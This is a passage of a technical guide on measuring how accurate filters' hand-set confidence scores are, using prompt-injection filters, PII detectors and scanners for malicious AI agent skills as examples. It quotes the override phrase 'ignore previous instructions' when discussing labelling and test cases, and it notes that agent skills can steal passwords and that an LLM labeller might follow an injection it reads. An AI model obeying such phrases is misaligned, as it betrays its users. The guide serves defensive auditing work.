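A filter with high precision can still miss much of what it should catch. On *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test set, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive data, while GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, found 74%.

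### Scanners for malicious agent add-ons

Many AI agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for a particular task. A malicious skill can steal passwords or install malware, so several companies and volunteers have written scanners, many of them based on patterns. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested some of these on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The last column below applies the formula for precision to a marketplace where one skill in 100 is malicious:

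| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YARA patterns | 73 | 49 | 60% | 1.1% |
| Cisco | 73 | 33 | 69% | 1.6% |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 | 40 | 63% | 1.3% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 60% | 1.1% |

In the test, 57% of the skills were malicious, so a scanner that flagged skills at random would have had a precision of about 57%. Three of the four scanners did only slightly better. OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised more alerts on harmless skills (11.7 on average) than on malicious ones (6.3), so a high alert count from it was not evidence that a skill was malicious.

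Cisco's scanner performed very differently in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), catching 6.5% of malicious skills and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. If one skill in 100 is malicious, those rates give a precision of about 14%, almost nine times the figure in the table. The two studies used different skills and different rules for turning the scanner's output into a verdict, so a confidence score for "flagged by Cisco" would need to specify both the set of skills and the rule.

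*After the Party* (2026) studied three scanners that check skills for the agent OpenClaw in a real marketplace. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. An audit of cases drawn from a pool of 276 put their precision between 51% and 75%. This is much higher than the precisions calculated above, but the audit also counted flags on merely suspicious skills as correct, and only one of the scanners relies on fixed rules. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found only 33 that all five flagged. This shows that "flagged as malicious" means different things in different scanners, though it doesn't show which scanners were right.

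ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* examined the five skills that each of eight scanners rated worst and found that none was malicious. These 40 results covered 35 different skills. In 31 results, the scanner had correctly found a risky pattern, but the pattern had a legitimate purpose. In the other nine, the scanner was wrong. Many of the skills were security tools, which contain attack patterns in order to detect them. One scanner that looks for hidden characters had flagged the invisible character that makes a symbol display as an emoji.

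The rules' precision here is 78% if they are meant to detect risky patterns and zero if they are meant to detect malicious skills.

The benchmark has serious limits. An AI agent did the classifying, and the scanners ran without their optional language models. The benchmark ranked skills by giving each finding one to four points for severity and adding them up, which pushes large skills with many findings up the ranking (one had 3,255 findings). The result is therefore a reason to avoid adding up severity points, but it doesn't test any scanner's own confidence scores. One scanner did catch all three skills known to be malicious, while Cisco's caught none.

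*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, reports a similar problem. A scan flagged 11 of its skills as having critical problems, but eight of these matched a known type of false alarm, in which a skill reads its own access key and contacts its own service. The maintainers were judging their own work, though they publish the scan and tell users to check each finding. Some scanners are designed to allow many false alarms. The one in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 91% of 186 planted problems but reported too many minor ones.

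### Hand-set weights against fitted ones

Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, is an example of fitting scores for a large set of hand-written rules. Each rule that matches a message adds its score to the total, and the filter treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5 by default. Volunteers ran the rules on mail they had already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. An optimiser then searched for the scores that gave the fewest errors, with extra weight on legitimate mail marked as spam. The developers set some scores by hand.

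This procedure makes the totals better at separating spam from other mail around the threshold, but the totals still aren't probabilities, and a rule's points don't measure its precision. Suppose two rules always fire on the same messages and are right 99% of the time. The optimiser could give them 2.5 points each, or 4.5 and 0.5, and the filter would make the same decisions. No published test seems to compare hand-set SpamAssassin scores with fitted ones on the same mail, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

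Hand-assigned weights have been compared with learned ones in web firewalls, which block attacks on websites. The OWASP Core Rule Set gives a request 5 points for each critical rule it matches, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice, and by default blocks requests that total 5 or more. The points reflect the severity of the attack rather than how likely the rule is to be right. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules but used a learning algorithm to set the weights. The fitted weights gave a better trade-off between attacks caught and false alarms, and the algorithm could drop more than 30% of the rules. This result shows better discrimination but provides no evidence about calibration, because a curve of attacks caught against false alarms would look the same if every total were doubled.

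An apparent gain from fitting can also come from a faulty test. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (2019) trained models on warnings from FindBugs, a Java scanner, to predict which ones developers would act on. Developers acted on between 3% and 34% of the warnings in the nine projects. One type of model reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The study treated FindBugs' own order as random without testing it. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) later found that the feature set behind such results leaked the answers to the models, and that some warnings appeared in both the training and the test data.

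In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that fitting often matters less than people expect. He compared formulas that weight every measurement equally with formulas fitted by regression. For students' grades at the University of Illinois, predictions from equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, and those from fitted weights had a correlation of 0.57 on new cases. Fitting did better at telling neurosis from psychosis, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. If every measurement points in the right direction, many different weights put people in nearly the same order, and weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance.

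This supports using rough weights in filters that add up several rules, though equal weights might have worked just as well as an engineer's choice of 0.85 for one rule and 0.9 for another. It also requires each rule to point in the right direction. Shire and Kim's keyword rules may have failed that condition on prompts about security, where they fired on 23% of harmless messages.

But the argument doesn't show that the scores are accurate probabilities. Dawes measured success by correlation, which doesn't change when every prediction is halved, so his measure can't detect miscalibration. For example, three hypothetical rules could have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 but precisions of 30%, 6% and 1%. The scores rank the rules correctly, but the ECE is 0.58 if the rules fire equally often. A filter that blocks at 0.8 would be wrong in seven out of ten blocks.

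### Learned filters as an indirect comparison

Learned filters get their scores from training data, so their calibration is only indirect evidence about hand-assigned scores. The ECEs below also cover both "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts, while an audit of rules covers only the inputs they match.

Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The average expected calibration error (ECE) hides large differences between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE on prompts ranged from 9% to 68%, and WildGuard's from 4% to 34%. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 93%, but its ECE was 35%.

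*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content filters on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all items ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. The worst-calibrated model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It correctly flagged nearly all the harmful items, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless ones, mostly with high confidence.

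Users of the filter don't know in advance which half an item belongs to, so the 0.030 is not reassuring. Splitting the items by the true answer can produce a gap even for a perfectly calibrated model, but usually not one this large. Almost all messages in ordinary traffic are harmless, so this model's overall ECE would be close to 0.73 there if those messages resembled the harmless ones in the test.

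In the same study, four guard models built for safety filtering were better calibrated than the general-purpose models. Their ECE averaged 0.13 on data with no known overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. However, two of the guard models missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items.

Newer designs had lower expected calibration error (ECE) in tests by their own developers. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, using masked diffusion, a technique in which a model fills in hidden words. Its average ECE was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a more conventional guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a small model that checks answers as another model writes them. Adjusting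 the scores with a single fitted number reduced this to 1.5%.

Na also examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. When Na allowed the guard to flag only 1% of harmless items, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been, because so many items had the same score. Hand-assigned scores can have the same problem, since no threshold can separate good rules from bad ones if every rule scores 1.0.

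Scores can also change when only the wording or the task changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which a guard model scored one polite refusal 0.98 for safety and another 0.41. Training the models to score paraphrases alike reduced ECE by up to 40%. *UniGuard* (2026) found that the confidence of a guard trained without a calibration step was unstable on new kinds of tasks, such as checking an agent's actions.

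### What to assume about an untested score

Rules for personal data have measured precisions from near zero for the older phone patterns to 100% for email addresses in two datasets. An untested score of 0.9 doesn't narrow that range much. If real cases are rare in the traffic, the score is more likely to be too high than too low, because 90% precision then requires an extremely low false positive rate. The ranking of the scores is a little more reliable than their values, at least where the engineers know which phrases attackers use and harmless users don't.

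Some hand-assigned scores are probably too low, such as Presidio's 0.01 for five-digit strings when the text is a list of addresses. There is also no standard correction. RuleForge's scores were off by 17 points, but subtracting 17 points would make no sense for a rule whose precision is 3%, or for one that is always right. A precision measured elsewhere is a useful first guess only if the rule, the definition of a real case and the traffic are similar.

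A rule with a badly overstated score can still be useful. Even if only one hit in four is right, the rule can be well worth having if it sends messages to a reviewer and a missed attack would do serious harm. Until someone has measured the rule's precision, the operator can show the reviewer which pattern matched and leave out the percentage.

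## Collecting labelled cases to test the scores

To measure a rule's precision, an auditor draws a random sample of its hits from live traffic and has people decide which are correct. The hits should come from the running filter's log, because a separately tested copy of the rules may behave differently. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found such a difference when they audited their own filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The rule engine they had tested separately fired on 6% of 1,521 harmless texts, but the full filter contained a different rule module, which fired on 53% of the same texts.

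The log should include hits that scored too low to trigger a block. User complaints can't replace the log, since users rarely report correct hits.

### Sampling hits rule by rule

A random sample of all hits would consist mostly of hits from the busiest rules. The auditor therefore samples each rule separately and takes extra draws from the rare ones. Here is an invented month:

| Rule | Hits | Hits labelled | Real hits among them | Hits that each label stands for |
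|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 900 | 100 | 80 | 9 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |

The labelled hits give the three rules precisions of 30%, 80% and 90%. To find the precision of the whole filter, the auditor multiplies each rule's real hits by the number in the last column, which gives 2,700 + 720 + 90 = 3,510 real hits out of 10,000, or 35%. The unweighted figure, 200 real hits out of 300 labelled, would overstate it at 67%.

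Uneven weights make the overall figure less accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often Pinterest users see forbidden content, tracks this loss with the effective sample size. To calculate it, square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the effective sample size is 122, so the 300 labels estimate the filter's precision about as well as 122 hits drawn at random from the whole log.

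If a rule can produce several scores, as Presidio's zip code rule does, each score needs its own sample.

### Finding what the rules missed

An auditor can't measure recall from flagged items alone. Facebook (2021) reported that its own systems, rather than users, had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, but noted that this figure leaves out whatever the company missed. The auditor also has to sample items that no rule flagged and weight them correctly.

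*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical medical example of what goes wrong otherwise. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. If we count only the biopsied patients, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan catches only 57%. This corrected figure depends heavily on how many missed cases the biopsies find. If they had found three instead of five, it would have been 69%.

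Missed attacks are usually much rarer than that. The earlier invented rule catches 300 of the 1,000 attacks in a million messages, so the 998,701 messages it doesn't flag include 700 attacks, about one in 1,430. A reviewer who reads 3,000 of them should expect to find two attacks and has a 12% chance of finding none. When an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, so finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,000. That would allow for about 1,000 missed attacks, so recall could be anything from 23% to 100%.

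The auditor can get a more precise estimate by using another detector to sort the unflagged messages into groups, then sampling more heavily from the suspicious ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor detector makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as people label a random sample from every group. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten groups reduced the standard deviation of the estimated recall from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

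Suppose a language model marks 10,000 of the unflagged messages as suspicious, and labellers find 30 attacks in a random sample of 500 of them. The estimate is then about 600 missed attacks among the 10,000, with a range of roughly 420 to 840. This puts the rule's recall at about 42% at most, since any attacks among the other 988,701 messages would lower it. Setting a lower limit on recall would still require a very large sample of those other messages.

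*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) took a similar approach to police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. A regular expression found candidate reports, and a model screened some of the reports that didn't match. The study multiplied the share of screened reports that the model flagged by the share of flagged reports that reviewers confirmed, then applied the result to all unmatched reports. It pooled the flagged reports across years because, with only a handful per year, one chance find could change the estimate severalfold.

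### Deciding what counts as real

Labellers need a written definition before they start. For prompt injection, it has to settle cases like these:

- a student quotes an attack and asks how it works
- a company's own security team tests the filter
- a customer unknowingly pastes in a web page with hidden instructions
- someone writes "ignore previous instructions" only to correct an earlier request

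There may be good reasons to decide any of these either way, but someone who decides after seeing the results can easily choose the option that makes the rule look good. In the benchmark of skill scanners described earlier, precision was 78% under one definition and zero under another.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a good labelling procedure. Two security researchers independently labelled 200 agent skills as vulnerable or harmless, using fixed definitions and without seeing the scanner's output. Each skill took 15 to 30 minutes. A third researcher joined the discussion of disputed cases. For a filter audit, labellers should see neither the score nor the rule that fired, since someone who sees "0.95, direct override" will tend to agree with it. Mixing in unflagged messages also keeps labellers from assuming that every message is suspect.

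The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Liu and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.83 before any discussion. Calculating it afterwards would have overstated the labellers' agreement.

Kappa can be misleading for very precise rules. Suppose two people agree on 92% of a rule's hits and each calls 80% of them real. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is 0.75. If each calls 95% of the hits real, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16, although they still agree on 92%. The auditor should report both kappa and the raw agreement rate.

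Some hits remain ambiguous even after a third person has looked at them. The simplest solution is to calculate precision twice, counting the ambiguous hits first as false and then as real. If 80 of 100 hits are real, 12 are false and 8 are unclear, precision is between 80% and 88%. A score of 0.95 is too high either way, so there is no need to settle the unclear cases. Leaving them out would give a single figure of 87%, which doesn't show the uncertainty.

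### The highest precision that labellers can observe

Labellers make mistakes, and these limit what an audit can show. Let *r* be the share of real hits that they label real, and *f* the share of false hits that they wrongly label real. Then

observed precision = *r* × true precision + *f* × (1 − true precision)

With *r* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the results are:

| True precision | Observed precision |
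|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% |

A rule that is always right seems to be right 95% of the time, so these labellers could never confirm a score of 0.99.

A third reviewer helps reduce labelling errors. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company checks its removals from Facebook and Instagram. Two people may review a sampled item, with a third to break ties. If each person is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, though, because the same confusing message can mislead all three.

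If experts relabel a random subset of the hits, the auditor can estimate *r* and *f* and reverse the formula:

true precision = (observed precision − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The subset should come from the same sampling design, as Dobi and colleagues recommend, because labellers may make more mistakes on some kinds of items than on others. The correction depends on accurate estimates of *r* and *f*, and it adds their uncertainty to the result.

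False labels are a much bigger problem for unflagged items. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in 1,000 is a violation and labellers wrongly mark one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the violations they report are mistakes. In an audit, these mistakes would make recall look much worse than it is. Labellers report few attacks among the unflagged messages, so the auditor can have an expert check every one.

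Dobi and colleagues label items with a language model, which cut costs by more than a factor of ten, and check its labels against those of experts. An auditor could do the same, but the model would have to read any prompt injections it labels and might follow one.

### Intervals and sample sizes

If 19 of 20 sampled hits are real, the measured precision is 95%, but the true precision could be quite different. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 85% to 105%. If all 20 hits were real, it would give 100% to 100%, even though 20 hits can't prove that a rule is never wrong. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that for samples of 20, this interval contains the true value only 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson interval.

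The Wilson interval contains every value of the true precision that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true precision were 76.4%, the standard error for 20 hits would be 9.5 points, and 95% would be just 1.96 standard errors away. Anything lower than 76.4% is therefore outside the interval. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 99.1%, so 19 out of 20 is compatible with a precision of about 76% to 99%. For *x* real hits out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n*, the limits are

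(*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √*n* / (*n* + 3.84) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.96/*n*)

In Python, `binomtest(19, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` from the SciPy library gives the same result. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends this interval or a similar Bayesian one for samples of 40 or fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion for tests of language models, and finds that the textbook interval is inadequate even with 100 items. The formula applies to one rule at a time. For a weighted average over several rules, the auditor can repeatedly resample the labelled hits within each rule and measure how much the average varies.

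The width of the confidence interval for precision depends on how many items the filter flagged, rather than the total number labelled. Liu and colleagues report their scanner's precision as 86.7%, plus or minus 4.7 points. That margin would be right for a sample of 200, the number of skills in their test, but precision is calculated only from the 60 skills the scanner flagged, of which 52 were vulnerable. The Wilson interval for 52 out of 60 is 76% to 93%.

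To support a high score, an auditor needs a long run of real hits. If a rule's precision were only 95%, the chance of 59 real hits in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. About 60 hits without an error are therefore enough to support a precision of at least 95% at the usual confidence level. One false hit raises the number considerably:

| Precision to support | Hits needed if none is false | Hits needed if one is false |
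|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are for a one-sided test of whether the precision is at least a given value. The Wilson interval allows for errors in both directions, so its lower limit doesn't reach 95% until 73 hits in a row are real. The auditor should also fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps labelling until the result looks good enough will eventually approve some bad rules by luck.

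Refuting a score takes far fewer hits than confirming one. If 10 of 20 hits are real, the 95% confidence interval for the rule's precision is 30% to 70%, which rules out a score of 0.9. A sensible plan is to label 20 hits per rule to find the worst scores, then draw a larger, fixed sample for the rules that remain in doubt. Measuring a precision near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 hits, and to within 5 points about 250. A rule that fires ten times a month takes half a year to produce 60 hits, and until then the auditor can only report a wide interval.

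### An accuracy report read closely

The accuracy report for Malwar (2026), a scanner for malicious agent skills, is unusually detailed and gives the result for every labelled file. Of the 31 files, 23 are malicious and 8 are harmless. The scanner flagged all the malicious files and one harmless one, so 23 of its 24 flags were correct, a precision of 95.8%.

The Wilson interval for a precision of 23 out of 24 is 80% to 99%, but it applies only to a collection in which three quarters of the files are malicious. For other collections, the false positive rate matters more, and it was measured on only eight benign files. One false alarm in eight is a rate of 12.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 47%. If 1% of files were malicious and the measured rates held, precision would be about 7%. It would be 31% if the false positive rate were at the low end of its interval and 2% if it were at the high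 end.

The false alarm came from Anthropic's official guide to writing skills, which contains example commands. The guide was one of three harmless files in the folder of real samples. The other five harmless files, with names like `hello_world.md`, caused no false alarms. Three files are too few to estimate a rate, but real documentation is probably harder for the scanner than a short example.

Malwar counts any verdict except "clean" as a detection, including "caution". If only "malicious" counted, the scanner would have caught 19 of the 23 malicious files, and 19 of its 20 flags would have been correct. This choice can matter much more for other filters. The filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited had a false positive rate of 11.7% when sending a message to human review counted as a flag, and 1.5% when only blocking did.

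The report also lists how often each rule fired. The rule behind the false alarm, which looks for attempts to stay on a computer permanently, fired 13 times. But the labels apply to whole files, and a rule can fire on a harmless line of a malicious file, so the count doesn't show the rule's precision. To test a confidence score for that rule, someone would have to label each of its 13 hits. Even if 12 were correct, the interval for the rule's precision would be about 67% to 99%.

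### Test sets that make rules look better than they are

Near-duplicates make a sample seem larger than it is. The 5,000 texts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used came from at most 1,286 independent sources, because many were copies or had been placed inside one of five templates. Treating each group of related texts as one unit widened the interval for the rule engine's false positive rate from 5.0–7.4% to 4.0–8.2%.

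The templates also changed the results. When the same harmless texts appeared inside a template, the full filter's false positive rate fell from 21% to 3%. Malicious texts had different templates, which contained phrases such as "hidden instruction", and detection rose from 86% to 98%. A test that looked only for the malicious templates would have caught 73% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 61% for the 93-pattern rule engine.

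Live traffic has near-duplicates too. If 50 of a rule's 60 hits come from one company's automatic email footer, the auditor has at most 11 independent cases. The copies still belong in the precision estimate, because the filter acts on each of them. To calculate the confidence interval, the auditor groups similar messages and resamples whole groups instead of single messages, so that the copies count as one case.

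Test files written by the rule's author are another problem, because an engineer who has just written a pattern for "ignore previous instructions" will probably write test attacks that contain that phrase and harmless examples that avoid it. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by using 500 skills to define the types of vulnerability, another 300 to tune the scanner, and a final 200, collected last, to test it. Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* points to a tool that splits artificial test data so that examples built from the same pattern stay in the same part. Live traffic avoids most of these problems, and 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to a commercial prompt filter, recommends it for that reason. The guide advises using at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. That is enough for a rough estimate of recall and the false positive rate,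 but it may include very few hits from any one rule.

Some projects require new rules to pass all of the project's own test cases. ctxsentry, which scans code repositories for prompt injections, has 20 malicious and 25 harmless test cases. Its developers ask anyone who adds a detector to add a test case and to keep recall at 100% with no false positives. This is a good way to catch changes that break something. But because the project rejects any version that scores lower, a perfect score gives almost no information about precision outside the test set. Even if the 25 harmless cases were a random sample, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 13%.

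The developers also ran the scanner on a production repository of 3,300 files. Their later changes reduced its findings there from 733 to 5, while it still detected every attack in the test set. They don't report how many of the 728 removed findings were false alarms, or how many of the remaining five are real. Labelling those five would take a few minutes, and labelling a random sample of the 728 would show whether the changes had made the scanner miss any real attacks.

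## Scoring the numbers against outcomes

Once people have labelled a rule's hits, the auditor can compare the rule's stated score with its precision. If a rule is scored 0.90 but only 60% of its hits are correct, the score is 30 percentage points too high. To tell whether a round of changes improved the scores overall, the auditor also needs a single figure for the whole set of rules. Nobody should be able to expect a better figure by stating a probability they don't believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

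### The Brier score and why it is proper

The Brier score is the average, over all hits, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hit is real, 0 if it isn't). For a hit scored 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the hit is real and 0.81 if it is false. The best possible Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts because forecasters could do well under older scoring systems by "hedging" instead of stating what they expected. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones used here. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained three times out of ten, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts distinguished wet periods from dry ones fairly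 well.

The proof that the score is proper is short. Suppose an engineer believes that a hit is real with probability *p* but states *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the hit is real and *q*² if it isn't, so the engineer expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The engineer can't change the last term, and the square is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating any other number raises the expected penalty.

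Absolute error looks like a simpler choice, but it rewards exaggeration. The expected penalty is then *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is above 0.5, the bracket is negative, so the penalty keeps falling as *q* rises to 1. For a rule that is right 60% of the time, the averages are:

| Stated score | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
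| 0.6 (correct) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Infinite |

An engineer who tuned scores to minimise absolute error would give 1 to every rule that is right more than half the time and 0 to every rule that is right less often.

People respond to this incentive. Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, paid 48 students to forecast moves in recordings of a simple two-player game, and allowed only forecasts from 10% to 90%. Students paid by a linear rule, which is equivalent to absolute error, put 33% of their forecasts at one of the two limits. The share was 20% under a rule equivalent to the Brier score and 2.5% under a logarithmic rule. But a proper rule doesn't make anyone a good forecaster. When students paid by the Brier-type rule gave a move the maximum of 90%, players made that move only 51% of the time.

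### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a hit with a score of *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) if the hit is real and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is false.

The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats scores near 0 or 1. The penalty for a false hit is 2.3 if its score was 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. At 1.0 the penalty is infinite, so a single phone number that passes the NHS checksum would give Presidio an infinite average, however well its other rules did. The auditor could cap all scores at 0.99 or 0.999, but the average would then depend on the cap. It is more informative to list the rules that have had a false hit at a score of 1.0, and to use the Brier score for the overall comparison.

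There are infinitely many other proper rules. The statistician Leonard Savage described their general form in 1971, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave a rigorous version. The general form comes from plotting an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability *p*, with higher scores being better. For the Brier score this curve is −*p*(1 − *p*), which starts at 0, falls to −0.25 in the middle and returns to 0. The expected score of someone who always states *q* is a straight line that touches the curve at *q* and lies below it everywhere else, so stating the true probability always gives the highest expected score. The tangent lines of any curve that bends upwards in this way define a proper rule.

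Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a result by Mark Schervish that connects these scores with thresholds. Suppose an operator blocks at threshold *t* because wrongly blocking a harmless message incurs a loss of *t* and letting an attack through incurs a loss of 1 − *t*. The operator's loss, averaged equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is half the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The Brier score is therefore a sensible summary for a filter with many users who choose different thresholds, but most of those thresholds are irrelevant to an operator who always blocks at 0.8.

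### Three parts of the Brier score

A poor Brier score can have several causes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in a formula that has become standard in weather forecasting (Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*):

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

**Reliability error** is the squared difference between a rule's score and its precision, averaged over all hits. It is zero if every score equals its rule's precision. Murphy called it "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better.

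**Resolution** is the squared difference between a rule's precision and the overall rate (the share of all hits that are real), again averaged over all hits. It is high if some rules are nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, and zero if all rules have the same precision. The formula subtracts resolution because higher resolution is better.

**Uncertainty** is the overall rate of real hits multiplied by one minus that rate. It doesn't depend on the scores. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of the hits are real.

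The formula follows from the proof above. By the same algebra, a rule with score *s* and precision *o* has an average squared error of (*s* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). Averaged over all hits, the first term is the reliability error and the second is the uncertainty minus the resolution. This holds for the second term because the average of the squared precisions exceeds the square of their average by their variance, which is the resolution.

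Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate the parts of the Brier score. The method uses three Brier scores, one for the stated scores, one for each rule's observed precision, and one for the overall rate applied to every hit. The reliability error is how much the filter's Brier score would fall if the observed precisions replaced its stated scores. The resolution is how much lower the Brier score is for the observed precisions than for the overall rate. The uncertainty is the Brier score of the overall rate.

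### An audit of four rules

The following example audit uses invented figures. A filter has four rules, and people have labelled every hit. (If they had labelled only a sample, each label would count for the number of hits it represents.) The last column gives the Wilson interval for precision.

| Rule | Stated score | Hits | Real | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% |
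| B | 0.85 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 20–31% |
| C | 0.70 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 13–29% |
| D | 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| All | 0.84 (average) | 520 | 209 | 40% | |

Rule A has 120 real hits, each with a squared error of 0.01, and 80 false hits, each with a squared error of 0.81, for a sum of 66. The sums for the other rules are 109.5, 41 and 0.95, so the total is 217.45. Dividing by 520 gives a Brier score of 0.418. If the stated confidence scores had been correct, the Brier score would have been about 0.126.

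Here is how much each rule adds to the reliability error and the resolution:

| Rule | Reliability error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| B | 0.138 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| D | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| All (before rounding) | 0.221 | 0.043 |

The uncertainty is 0.402 × 0.598, or 0.240, so the Brier score (reliability error minus resolution plus uncertainty) is 0.221 − 0.043 + 0.240 = 0.418. Rule B accounts for more than 60% of the reliability error, so the auditor should start there. Rule D has 4% of the hits but accounts for over a quarter of the resolution, because its precision is far from the overall rate.

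The score of 0.418 means more beside some alternatives:

| What the filter states for each hit | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' scores | 0.418 | 1.148 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| The overall rate, 40%, every time | 0.240 | 0.674 |
| Each rule's observed precision | 0.197 | 0.579 |

As probabilities, the engineers' scores are worse than assigning 50% to every hit. But the engineers ranked the rules correctly by precision, with D highest, followed by A, B and C. The AUROC among these hits is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. Replacing all four scores with 0.40 would improve the Brier score but lose this ranking.

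The logarithmic penalty splits the same way, as *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* explains. The reliability error is 1.148 − 0.579 = 0.569, the resolution is 0.674 − 0.579 = 0.095, and the uncertainty is 0.674. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to all proper scores.

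### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated scores along the bottom and the share of real hits up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. For the four rules it looks like this:

```
Share real
1.00 |                                     /
0.95 |                                D
0.90 |                           /
0.85 |                      /
0.80 |                 /
0.75 |            /
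0.70 |       /
0.65 |  /
0.60 |                           A
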